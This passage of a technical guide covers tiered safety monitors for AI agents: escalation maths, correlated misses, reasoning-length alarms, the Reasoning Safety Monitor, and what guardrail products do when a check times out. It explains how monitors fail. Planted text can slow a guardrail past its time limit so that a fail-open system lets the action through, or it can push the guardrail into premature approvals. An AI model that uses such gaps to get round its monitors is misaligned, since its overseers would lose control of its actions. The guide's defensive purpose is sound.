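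This changes the arithmetic of recall. If the probe flags a share u of harmful cases outright and escalates a share m, the system's recall is:

r = u + m × r₂

Suppose a screen misses 5% of harmful cases, as in the earlier example, but flags 60% outright and escalates 35%. With r₂ = 0.90, recall is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.915, compared with 0.855 when the second check can overturn every flag. However, the second check can no longer correct the screen's most confident false alarms.

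A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination did better than either alone. One likely reason is that they made different mistakes. Flash missed 6.1% of the harmful requests in very long prompts, while the probe missed 3.0%. When the harmful purpose emerged over several turns of conversation, Flash missed 14% and the probe missed 26%.

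The advantage is less certain than the saving. The error measure is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses, and the error bars of most combinations overlap. The system judges prompts, so the results don't show how well it would judge an agent's actions. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the number of errors.

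### Escalating where a second look would help

The usual rule for two tiers is to escalate whatever the screen is unsure about. But a second look is wasted if the second check is equally unsure, and harmful if it is wrong where the screen was right. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, escalate cases by the expected benefit instead. For an input x with the true label y, they define the value of consulting the second check, which they call the expert, as:

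v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

The value v is positive when the expert assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than the probe does. The correct answer isn't known for a new case, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe on labelled examples to predict v from the model's activations. The system consults the expert when the predicted v exceeds a threshold.

Two of their cases show the difference. The task was to recognize high-stakes conversations. In the first case, the safety probe gave a routine wrist scan report an uncertain but correct score, while the expert was confidently wrong. A rule that escalates uncertain cases would have replaced the right answer with the wrong one. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe confidently misclassified the stakes as low, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate the case. The second probe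 predicted that escalation would help, and the expert corrected the answer.

Pona and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. They first discard any threshold that costs more than another without performing better. They then test the remaining ones on a separate set of cases, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first one that can't be shown to stay within the budget. Of those that pass, they use the one with the best estimated performance. The result satisfies:

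Pr(R_B ≤ α_B) ≥ 1 − δ

Here R_B is the true escalation rate, α_B is the budget, and δ, set at 10%, is the accepted chance that R_B exceeds α_B. The same procedure can instead guarantee a level of accuracy while keeping escalations as low as it can.

With a budget of 35% and a strong expert, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule that escalated the most uncertain cases. With an expert that was worse than the probe overall, the advantage was 6.6 points, because the method escalated only about 35% of cases however large the budget was. The gain with a strong expert is modest, probably because the benefit of escalating a case is hard to predict. The second probe's predictions of that benefit had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values.

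The guarantee is useful because thresholds that look safe on the data used to choose them often fail on new data. Li set thresholds to miss 5% of harmful or otherwise important cases and found miss rates of up to 17% on held-out data. When Pona and colleagues required 80% accuracy, choosing a threshold that had met the target on past cases failed in 43.6% of 500 trials, compared with 5.6% for their method. But their method escalated 45% of cases instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials it found no threshold with the required guarantee.

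The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases and all later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent's work doesn't fit this well, because the billing agent's 40 actions depend on one another and next month's task may be quite different. The budget is an average over many cases, so it doesn't prevent a burst of escalations in a single hour. Accuracy is also a poor target when harm is rare. Pona and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, but if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a check that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. An operator would need a guarantee on recall, which requires many labelled examples of harmful actions.

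### What the screen clears

The main objection to tiers is that nobody reviews what the screen lets through. Even an excellent second check can't catch the 50 harmful actions in 1,000 that never reach it, and its records contain no trace of them. This is part of why the tiered monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested caught few harmful runs early.

One option is to always send certain actions to the reasoning check, so that the screen's misses don't affect them. If the billing agent's four hard-to-undo actions always go to that check, and the screen escalates 5% of the other 36, the checks add about 25 seconds and the run takes about 185 seconds.

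A screen that judges one action at a time can also miss harm that builds gradually. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, adds up the risk scores of the last five steps and escalates when the total exceeds 1.0. Five steps that each score 0.25 would trigger it, although none looks alarming alone. FinHarness sends the remaining steps to a cheaper language model, so every step is judged.

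The operator can also review a random sample of cleared actions. Lawyers have long used such samples when software sorts documents for a court case, to estimate elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the field's fixation on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points.

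A sample of that size is nearly useless when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are harmful, and the screen catches 950 of them while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. The cleared actions then include 50 harmful ones among about 949,000, or one in 19,000. A sample of 2,399 would probably contain none, but it would also contain none about 8% of the time if the screen caught no harmful actions at all. To show with 95% confidence that the screen misses no more than a tenth of the harmful actions, the operator would need a sample of roughly 28,500 with no harmful actions in it.

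People would need 475 hours to review that many at one minute each. The reasoning check would need 32 hours of machine time, and no agent would have to wait for it. The problem would then be its false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when violations are rare, a reviewer's false positives distort the estimate far more than its misses do. If the reasoning check wrongly flagged 0.4% of the sample, it would produce 114 false alarms and perhaps one or two real finds. A person would need a couple of hours to review them all.

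An operator can make the sample more efficient by drawing more heavily from actions that the screen scored as somewhat suspicious and giving each of these less weight in the estimate. This works only if the scores help predict the screen's mistakes, and very unequal weights make the estimate less precise.

The choice of measure also matters. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) distinguishes unaudited errors as a share of all errors from unaudited errors as a share of all decisions. If errors are rare, the second figure stays below its target even with no auditing. Repeated testing can also mislead an operator. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that reviewers who keep adjusting a system and drawing new samples until one passes are likely to stop at a sample that passed by chance.

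Random review is still the best way to find out what a screen misses in real use, but it prevents little of the damage. If a random 2% of cleared actions get a second look, 98% of the screen's misses go through.

### Errors that the tiers share

Sampling with the second check doesn't reveal harm that both checks overlook. If the checks miss shares q₁ and q₂ of harmful cases, the share that both miss is:

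q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity to examine systems in which any layer can block a request. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, independent checks would both miss 0.5% of harmful cases. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both miss 2.5%, five times as many.

If both checks have to flag an action before the system blocks it, overlapping misses increase recall, because two misses on the same action let through one harmful action instead of two. With the same numbers, recall rises from 0.855 to 0.875. Shared false alarms are the greater concern in this design. If each check flags 5% of harmless actions, the system blocks 0.25% of them when the errors are independent and 1.7% when the correlation is 0.3.

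There are good reasons to expect some correlation between the checks' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more when the models are more accurate, come from the same developer or share an architecture. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards around a small open model and could not show that any pair failed independently. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were hard for every safeguard. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the full set should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

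Human review may share errors with a classifier too. In Anthropic's study, people refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If those testers had reviewed everything auto mode approved, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Inattention explains most of the low refusal rate, but the commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

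Combining different kinds of checks helps. On attempts to defeat Anthropic's classifiers, the probe's scores correlated less with the large classifier's than the small classifier's did, and averaging the probe with the large classifier worked better than averaging the two classifiers. A second check can also help when it uses the same model but gives it a different task. Auto mode's two stages use one model and the same text, yet the second overturns 95% of the first's false alarms. The second stage cannot catch what the first one misses, however, because it never reads what the first one clears.

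### Too many escalations

The saving from tiers disappears if the screen escalates too much. Suppose the billing agent starts reorganizing databases, and the screen, which was tuned on ordinary repairs, flags 60% of its actions. The checks then add 98 seconds instead of 10. If several agents share the machine that runs the reasoning check, its load is 12 times what the operator planned for, and the queue delays all the agents.

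A calibrated budget doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee no longer holds when the work changes. The operator can set a hard limit on escalations, but must then decide what to do with actions flagged beyond it. If the operator treats the screen's flag as final, the false-positive rate rises to the screen's own, which in auto mode would mean going from 0.4% back to 8.5%.

Auto mode's limits don't address this problem because they count only blocks. An agent never reaches them if the second stage keeps clearing the actions that the first stage flags. An operator could also count each agent's escalations and alert someone when the rate is far above normal. This protects other users and may reveal that the agent's work has changed or something has gone wrong.

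Raising the screen's threshold doesn't always reduce false alarms enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* explains that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 10% of harmless cases, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 10%. A screen that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust unless the operator can also read its confidence. It may be easier to send such a screen fewer actions, as Claude Code does by exempting file searches and edits inside the project.

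## Unusually long reasoning as a warning sign

Unusually long reasoning by a guardrail could also be a reason to escalate. Suppose the reasoning check usually writes about 200 tokens on each of the billing agent's actions, then writes 2,000 on a routine edit. The edit may be a hard case, the check may be stuck in a loop, or someone may have planted text in a file to mislead or delay it. An alarm on length is attractive because counting tokens takes almost no compute, but it is less useful the more often long reasoning has a harmless cause.

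Reasoning depth is how much reasoning a model produces before it answers. An operator can measure it in tokens, steps or seconds. Tokens are usually the best choice for an alarm, because elapsed time also increases when the machine is busy, and the number of steps depends on where the model puts its paragraph breaks.

### What length does and doesn't show

The agent and the guardrail need separate alarms because they reason at length for different reasons. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two models for agents, notes that long reasoning in agent work mostly consists of running code, using tools and reading the results. An agent that can't finish usually makes more calls to the model, each of ordinary length. If the billing agent made 200 calls instead of 40, an alarm on the length of each call would not go off, even though the total output was five times normal.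 Nvidia therefore tracks total output per run and the share of runs in which a call reaches its output limit. A guardrail's checks are separate judgements, so the length of each one is more informative.

Length is also different from repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, one small model looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most probable next token. Choosing tokens more randomly removed most of the loops, but the responses were still much longer than those of the larger model whose answers it had learned from. Counting exact repeats can also detect a loop late. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that models go over the same ideas in different words before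 they repeat themselves verbatim.

Reasoning can drift off the task without repeating anything. A guardrail that should decide whether the billing agent may delete a folder might start analyzing the software fault instead. Detecting this requires some reading of the text. *Know When to Stop* (2026) looks for repetition, hedging, abandoned approaches and contradictions. It compares responses within a group to avoid penalizing solutions that have to be long.

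A high token count doesn't show that the reasoning is bad, either. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) measured how much OpenAI's o1, now an old model, overthought when working as an agent. Its overthinking scores were 35% higher at the low reasoning setting than at the high one, which uses more tokens.

### A baseline and a score

An alarm for long reasoning needs a baseline for each kind of task. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) measured one model's reasoning on 15 sets of medical questions. Most questions took 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but some took more than 10,000, and the pattern differed from set to set. For the billing agent, the operator could keep separate baselines for edits, shell commands and database changes.

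Token counts can't fall below zero but can become very large, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

x = (ln n − ln m) / σ

Here n is the number of tokens in the check, m is the median for that kind of task, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the token counts. With a median of 200 and σ = 0.5, a 2,000-token check scores ln 10 / 0.5 = 4.6, meaning it is 4.6 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. If the median for database changes is 600 tokens and σ is the same, a 2,000-token check of a database change scores only 2.4. The operator can calculate the score while the check is still running, because the count only goes up.

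If the logarithms followed a normal distribution, about two checks in a million would score above 4.6, so a system that runs 100,000 checks a day would have one such false alarm every five days. Real lengths vary more. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. The 99th percentile of length was on average 10.8 times the median for the same prompt. A normal distribution fitted the logarithms adequately for only 60% of the prompts, while the log-t distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted 91%. Under a log-t distribution with the same median and a scale of 0.5, about 0.7% of harmless checks would score above 4.6, which would give the operator nearly 700 false alarms a day.

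Guardrail verdicts may vary less in length than chatbot replies, but the operator should still set the threshold from the lengths of past harmless checks instead of a normal distribution table. Even one median per task may be a poor summary. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found two peaks in the output lengths of reasoning models, close to the models' output limits. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that, in one of its modes, writes reasoning only where it predicts difficulty. The operator would have to count the easy checks in that mode separately, because they contain no reasoning and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

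Another possible baseline is a predicted reasoning length for each check. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a predictor that estimates, before a model starts reasoning, how long it will reason. In a small test, the predictions showed some promise for recognizing questions altered to prolong the reasoning. But if the altered text raises both the predicted and actual lengths, the difference between them will look normal, and an unusually high prediction would be the better warning.

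### A running sum for slow drift

An alarm on single checks misses a small change that persists. Suppose something the billing agent reads raises the typical check from 200 tokens to 330, one standard deviation above the baseline. If the scores were normally distributed, it would take more than 6,000 checks on average for one to exceed 4.6. A running sum can detect the change much sooner:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

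Here x_t is the score of check t, and the running sum S starts at zero. Each check adds its score minus an allowance k, and the sum never falls below zero, so a long period of normal checks can't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S_t passes a threshold h. With k = 0.5, the scores 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6 produce sums of 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.1.

Statisticians call this method CUSUM, and it dates from 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, adding up the logarithm of how many times likelier each observation is after the change than before it. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and their mean rises from 0 to δ, the logarithm for a score x is δx − δ²/2, or δ(x − δ/2). The allowance k should therefore be half the expected rise, which is 0.5 for a rise of one standard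 deviation.

With a threshold of h = 5, the alarm would take about ten checks to detect that rise and would go off by mistake roughly once in 930 normal checks. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. A single 2,000-token check would add 4.1 to the sum, nearly enough to set off the alarm alone, so the operator may want to cap how much any one check can add.

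Duan and colleagues tested a running sum on the related problem of predicting when a reasoning model is about to loop, taking x_t from a probe instead of token counts. Across eight models, the method caught 64 to 76% of loops early, usually more than 40 sentences before the repetition began, but it also flagged 24 to 34% of normal responses. It required the sum to stay above the threshold for several steps, and without that rule the false positive rate was 40 to 62%. Even the lower false positive rates are far too high for an alarm that runs on every check.

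Baselines also transfer badly from one model to another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied a running sum to agents' observable behavior, including delay and output length. A monitor calibrated on one model and used on another ranked failing runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, close to chance, and raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, the ranking was right 89% of the time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied running-sum settings developed on GPT-4o-mini unchanged to two other models, and they detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one and 1 of 18 on the other. An operator who changes the guardrail's model therefore has to collect a new baseline.

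It is harder to decide how often to renew the baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents change or their inputs adapt. But a baseline that updates automatically can absorb the drift it is meant to reveal. If it moved every day and reasoning grew by 5% a day, checks would double in length in two weeks while each day's scores rose by only 0.1, well below the allowance. It is safer to keep the old baseline until someone has found out why the lengths changed.

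### The Reasoning Safety Monitor

A monitor can also read the reasoning itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, introduced the Reasoning Safety Monitor in March. (This is a different team from the one that tested guardrails on a household robot.) They consider a chain of reasoning safe if it has three properties. It must be logically consistent, it must be no longer than the problem warrants, and planted text must not divert it. They divide violations into nine types of error:

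- in reading the problem: misinterpretation, missing constraints, and wrong translation of words into symbols;
- in working it out: logical fallacies, calculation errors and inconsistency;
- in managing the process: loops, drift from the goal and premature conclusions.

People labelled the errors in 4,155 chains of reasoning and found all nine types. Of these chains, 1,044 were ordinary solutions to mathematics problems and 3,111 came from models under four kinds of manipulation.

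The monitor is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that lists the nine error types. It runs beside the model that is solving the problem. Each time that model finishes a paragraph, the monitor reads the problem and all the reasoning so far, then judges the newest step. It returns a yes or no, the error type, a confidence score, a quotation and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the system stops the model. The prompt includes an instruction not to flag guesses and questions, since a model may consider a wrong idea before rejecting it.

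Wang and colleagues tested four models in this role and measured how often each pinpointed the first faulty step. They also tried a shorter prompt without the list of errors.

| Model used as the monitor | Faulty step located, with the list | Without the list | Loops located, with the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 66.0% | 62% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.6% | 78.7% | 98% | 90% |
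| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.6% | 66.9% | 88% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 63.1% | 94% | 2% |

The best result, 87.11%, is well above the 68% of a model trained to score steps in mathematics. The list matters most for loops, probably because no single sentence in a loop has to be false. Even the best monitor located only 42% of missing constraints. The test set had 450 chains, and the scores imply 50 for each type of error. Wang and colleagues also describe drawing 50 chains from each of six sources, which would give only 300, so the make-up of the set is unclear.

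The monitor running on Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 correct chains, a false positive rate of 1.04%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. All 193 chains were solutions to mathematics problems, where errors are more clearly defined than in judgements about an agent's actions.

The monitor greatly reduced the models' token use in four tests of manipulation meant to waste computing power. Without it, the models used 3.4 to 33.9 times their normal number of tokens. With it, they used 0.11 to 0.67 times the normal number in three tests and 4.69 times in the fourth. A figure below 1 means the monitor usually stopped the model before it would normally have finished, so the user often got no answer. The figures exclude the monitor's own tokens, although it rereads the whole chain at every step.

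Wang and colleagues call the added delay negligible, but they timed the monitor only on manipulated runs, not on ordinary work, where most users would experience the delay. In one test the monitor lengthened the run by 4%. In others it shortened the run by stopping it, in one case from more than 428 seconds to less than 4.

In one failure, a model got into a loop without starting a new paragraph, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but hit its own output limit while trying to quote the repeated text. The run took 50 seconds instead of 42. A simple token counter would have stopped the model much sooner, and the repeated text could not have slowed the counter down.

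Wang and colleagues used the Reasoning Safety Monitor to watch models solving mathematics and general-knowledge problems, and they leave agents to future work. Their summary calls the monitor robust, but they acknowledge that its robustness against deliberate evasion needs more study. No published study appears to have tested a length alarm on guardrails that judge agents. *From Shield to Target* comes closest, but it examines the weakness rather than this remedy.

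### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company runs 100,000 checks a day and someone has manipulated 100 of them. An alarm that detects 95% of manipulated checks and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives these results:

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 95 |
| Not manipulated | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. Reviewing all the alarms at one minute each would take a person about 18 hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Improving detection from 95% to 100% would add five real alarms.

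The Reasoning Safety Monitor's measured false-alarm rate of 1.04% is close to the 1% in this example, but it comes from a test on only 193 correct chains, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. The share of alarms that are real would be about 49% at the lowest rate and 2.5% at the highest. The test is therefore much too small to show whether people could keep up with the alarms.

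Alarms that share a cause are easier to handle. *From Shield to Target* points out that a manipulated file or web page can affect every action that touches it. If 30 alarms in a day involve the same file, a reviewer can examine the file once. Grouping alarms by file or page would also make manipulation easier to distinguish from hard cases scattered across many files, though a hard file can produce a cluster too.

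### From long reasoning to manipulation

The 95% and 1% in the example are assumptions. An operator who treats long reasoning as evidence of manipulation relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Manipulation makes the guardrail reason much longer than usual.
2. Harmless actions rarely have that effect.
3. Manipulation is common enough for real alarms not to drown among false ones.
4. The operator can measure the length of the reasoning.

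Manipulation meant to slow the guardrail down lengthens its reasoning. According to *From Shield to Target*, an affected action can take dozens of times more computation. A check 24 times its usual length would score 6.4 in the example above, so an alarm would easily detect it. But someone who wants the guardrail to approve a harmful action doesn't need to make it reason for longer. In one of the four kinds of manipulation that Wang and colleagues studied, a third of the labelled errors were premature conclusions, where the model skips reasoning it should have done. A length alarm could miss these cases, which are more dangerous because the agent goes ahead with a false approval.

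The claim that harmless actions rarely cause long reasoning is the weakest part of the argument. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gave six reasoning models pairs of offensive posts to compare. The models used 51 to 306% more reasoning tokens on harder pairs, and 109 to 1,009% more in another comparison. The largest increase would put an ordinary hard case 4.8 standard deviations above the mean in the example, farther than the suspicious 2,000-token check. Nobody had manipulated these models; they were making difficult judgements about content, which is close to what a guardrail does.

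Loops are a somewhat better sign, but they have harmless causes too. Errors in managing the process made up at most 1.7% of all errors in the ordinary solutions to one set of advanced problems, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors strongly indicate manipulation. However, their ordinary solutions came from an older collection, and Duan and colleagues found that loops of repeated statements are much more common in reasoning models than in other language models. With no attacker involved, one small reasoning model looped 62% of the time on problems designed to provoke loops and on 7.5% of questions from a general benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of the problems designed to provoke loops and on none of the general benchmark questions. The small model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped more often on harder problems, with loops on 51% of the hardest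 contest problems and 13% of the easiest.

Even if the other premises hold, manipulation is still unlikely after an alarm if it was rare to begin with. In the base-rate example, the alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 95, from 1:999 to about 1:10.5. If the guardrail is judging hard cases, of which perhaps 10% run long without manipulation, the same alarm multiplies the odds by only 9.5.

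Operators can usually measure reasoning length, though not always in a useful form. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give customers a summary of the reasoning but charge for all the tokens. An operator who rents such a model can run a length alarm on the reported count but can't search the full text for loops or drift. *CoIn* (2025) adds that customers can't verify the count. Length can't serve as a warning for some guardrails because it never varies. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes one that always reasons in 32 special tokens and writes no text, which also means nobody can slow it down by making it write more.

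The argument therefore doesn't support treating every long check as an attack. An alarm is still justified because a check that runs ten times longer than usual takes up capacity and delays the agent, whether the cause is manipulation, a difficult case or a loop. An operator has good reason to act on it without knowing the cause.

### Responding to an alarm

The operator can interrupt the check, move it to a separate queue or ask for a second check. To compare these options, suppose the reasoning check writes 50 tokens a second, so 200 tokens take 4 seconds. If the scores are normally distributed, an alarm that flags 1% of harmless checks goes off at about 640 tokens, or 13 seconds. A 2,000-token check would take 40 seconds.

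Interrupting the check at that point saves 27 seconds and frees the machine immediately. But in the base-rate example, it also cuts short 999 checks of harmless actions a day, and the operator has to decide what happens to those actions. An abrupt cut-off may also leave no usable answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) limited reasoning models to 16 tokens when they scored texts for safety, and the models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned empty answers. It would be better to stop the reasoning with some tokens to spare and ask the guardrail for a verdict based on what it has written so far.

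Such an early verdict may be nearly as good as a later one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.03 between the length of a guardrail's reasoning and the correctness of its verdict. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. But that guardrail moderated content rather than judging an agent's actions. If someone has planted misleading text, that text may also both lengthen the reasoning and make the early verdict wrong.

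Moving the check to a separate queue protects other agents without discarding the verdict, though the agent that sent the check still has to wait. The operator also has to make sure that long checks eventually run, because a scheduler that always takes the shortest job first can leave them waiting indefinitely under heavy load. The scheduler in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* gives each request a score based on its expected length and runs those with the lowest scores first. It multiplies the score by 0.9 for every 30 seconds of waiting, which gradually moves long requests forward.

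A second check is the only one of these responses that helps separate real alarms from false ones. Running a 4-second check on all 1,094 alarms would take 73 minutes of machine time a day. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, people would have about 136 left to review, and 63% of those would be real. However, a second reasoning model that reads the same text may run long too. A fixed rule, a fast classifier, or a check that reads only the request and the proposed action is safer.

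The operator can also run the same check again. Lengths vary by chance, so if a harmless text has a 1% chance of running long, it will do so twice in a row only once in 10,000 times. A second long run therefore suggests that something in the text caused both. The operator still can't tell whether the text is manipulative or merely difficult, and if it is manipulative, the operator has to wait through the delay twice.

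When the agent's own reasoning triggers the alarm, there is more to repair. Dubey returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. This rescued 45% of failing runs, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73% using about one extra model call per run. Going back is safe only if the agent hasn't changed anything outside its own workspace since that step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes setting an agent's budget in advance, enforcing it during the run and allowing a limited recovery, but it protects agents, not the guardrails that check them.

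For the billing agent, the best response depends on the action. If the alarm goes off while an edit to the private copy of the code is being checked, the operator can interrupt the check and ask for an early verdict, because a mistake there is easy to reverse. If it goes off before the agent deletes the old records, the deletion should wait while the check moves to a separate queue and a different kind of check examines the request.

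## When the check gives no answer in time

An operator who interrupts a long check still has to decide what happens to the action. The same problem arises when the guardrail's machine crashes, the network fails or the guardrail returns text that the program can't read. A check can therefore allow the action, block it or produce no verdict.

### Time limits and token budgets

A time limit ends the wait for a verdict after a fixed number of seconds, while a token budget ends the check itself once the guardrail has written a fixed number of tokens. The billing agent's reasoning check writes 50 tokens a second and usually finishes in 4 seconds, so the operator might set a time limit of 10 seconds and a budget of 400 tokens, which take 8 seconds to write.

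A budget stops a guardrail that reasons for too long, and the cutoff is the same however busy the machine is. But it has no effect if the check is stuck in a queue or the service is down, because the guardrail isn't writing anything. A time limit covers those failures too, but under heavy load it also cuts off ordinary checks that spent most of their 10 seconds waiting to start. With both limits, the budget usually runs out first and leaves 2 seconds to ask the guardrail for an early verdict.

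Each limit needs a rule for whether the action goes ahead if no verdict arrives in time. Hadrian, which passes requests to language models through guardrails, has separate settings for the time limit and this rule. In its example, the limit is 5,000 milliseconds and the operator sets the result of a timeout to "block" or "allow". An operator who sets only a limit gets the rule the software's developers chose.

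The time limit also has to suit the check. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service, which has one second to answer. A classifier that takes 50 milliseconds would finish well within that limit, but the billing agent's 4-second reasoning check would always miss it. If the system treated a missing answer as approval, that check would never stop an action.

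### Failing open and failing closed

When a check gives no verdict, it fails open if the system lets the action through and fails closed if the system refuses it. Both terms apply only to missing verdicts, so a guardrail that wrongly approves a deletion has not failed open.

The strongest argument for failing open is that the check is less important than the work it would stop. Suppose 200 copies of the billing agent share a guardrail that is down for an hour. If it fails closed, every agent stops at its next checked action, although nearly all of those actions are harmless. A refusal can also leave the billing system broken if an agent has already changed the database but not yet published the software that depends on the change. Failing open is most reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse and something else, such as a sandbox, limits the damage.

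The best argument for failing closed is that some harm is permanent, and a system that fails open lets a lot of it through during an outage. If 200 agents each take one action every 4 seconds, they take 180,000 actions in an hour. If one in 1,000 is harmful, 180 harmful actions go ahead without review. Failing open also turns anything that slows the guardrail into a way around it. If a confusing file makes the guardrail reason past its time limit, the action that touches the file goes through. If the check fails closed, the same file stops the agent, which disrupts work but is easy to notice, whereas an unreviewed action may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

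cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, which documents a plugin for the Prisma AIRS security scanner, describes the choice as security against availability. That is a fair summary for most actions, but it leaves out cases like the half-finished database change, where refusing is the less safe option.

### What products do by default

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it denies an action if the server that reviews actions gives no verdict. However, if the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request and the program can't shorten it, the user in an interactive session gets an ordinary approval prompt instead.

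The same product has the opposite default for hooks, checks that users write and attach to points in the agent's loop. If a hook that runs before a tool call times out, the call continues to the normal permission checks, which may still stop it. Anthropic warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a call. A mistyped file path has the same result, because the hook never starts. Users can set a hook to block the action when it fails, but they have to know to do so.

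Copilot Studio also fails open by default. According to Microsoft's announcement of the feature, which predates the current documentation, the agent assumes approval if no response arrives within one second. Administrators can now choose to block instead. CrowdStrike, whose security service can supply the verdict, confirms in its documentation, *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, that this setting covers timeouts. The feature is still in preview, so the default may change.

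Smaller guardrail products differ just as much. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that fails closed, while Mend lets a request continue unless the developer turns on a strict setting. Fiddler has separate defaults for two kinds of failure.

| Product | What fails | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (Anthropic) | the server gives no verdict | refuse |
| Claude Code, user's hook (Anthropic) | the hook times out before a tool call | continue to the other permission checks |
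| Copilot Studio (Microsoft) | the outside service takes over a second or returns an error | allow |
| Fiddler guardrail (Fiddler) | the service is unreachable | refuse |
| Fiddler guardrail (Fiddler) | a check inside the service times out | allow |
| Vigil Guard (LiteLLM) | the service is unreachable | refuse |
| Prisma AIRS plugin (cdot65) | the scan fails or times out | refuse |
| Mend guardrails (Mend) | the guardrail fails to run | allow |

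By default, Fiddler's guardrail refuses requests when it is disconnected but lets them through when a check runs too long. An operator who tests it only by disconnecting it might wrongly conclude that it always fails closed. The safest test is to cause each kind of failure separately and record whether the action runs.

General security guidance such as OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* sets no rule for an action whose safety check has timed out. The OWASP entry recommends timeouts, limits on each user's requests, limits on queued and total actions, and graceful degradation, meaning that an overloaded system keeps some of its functions instead of failing completely. Graceful degradation could support either allowing the action or blocking it. TrueFoundry, whose software manages access to models and tools, uses the phrase for a setting that blocks violations but lets requests through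 when the guardrail itself fails. An agent that can only read files until the check recovers also keeps some of its functions, with much less risk.

### Between allowing and refusing

An operator has options besides running the action or ending the task. The table lists the main alternatives for the billing agent, with delays counted from the end of the time limit.

| Response | Further delay | Main risk |
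|---|---|---|
| Refuse this action and let the agent plan another | about 7 s to generate and check a new action | another timeout, or a worse route to the same result |
| Apply fixed rules | under 0.1 s | harm that the rules don't cover |
| Drop to read-only access | none for reading; changes wait for the check to recover | unfinished changes, and possible leaks |
| Queue the action for a person | minutes or hours | careless approval, or approval based on old facts |

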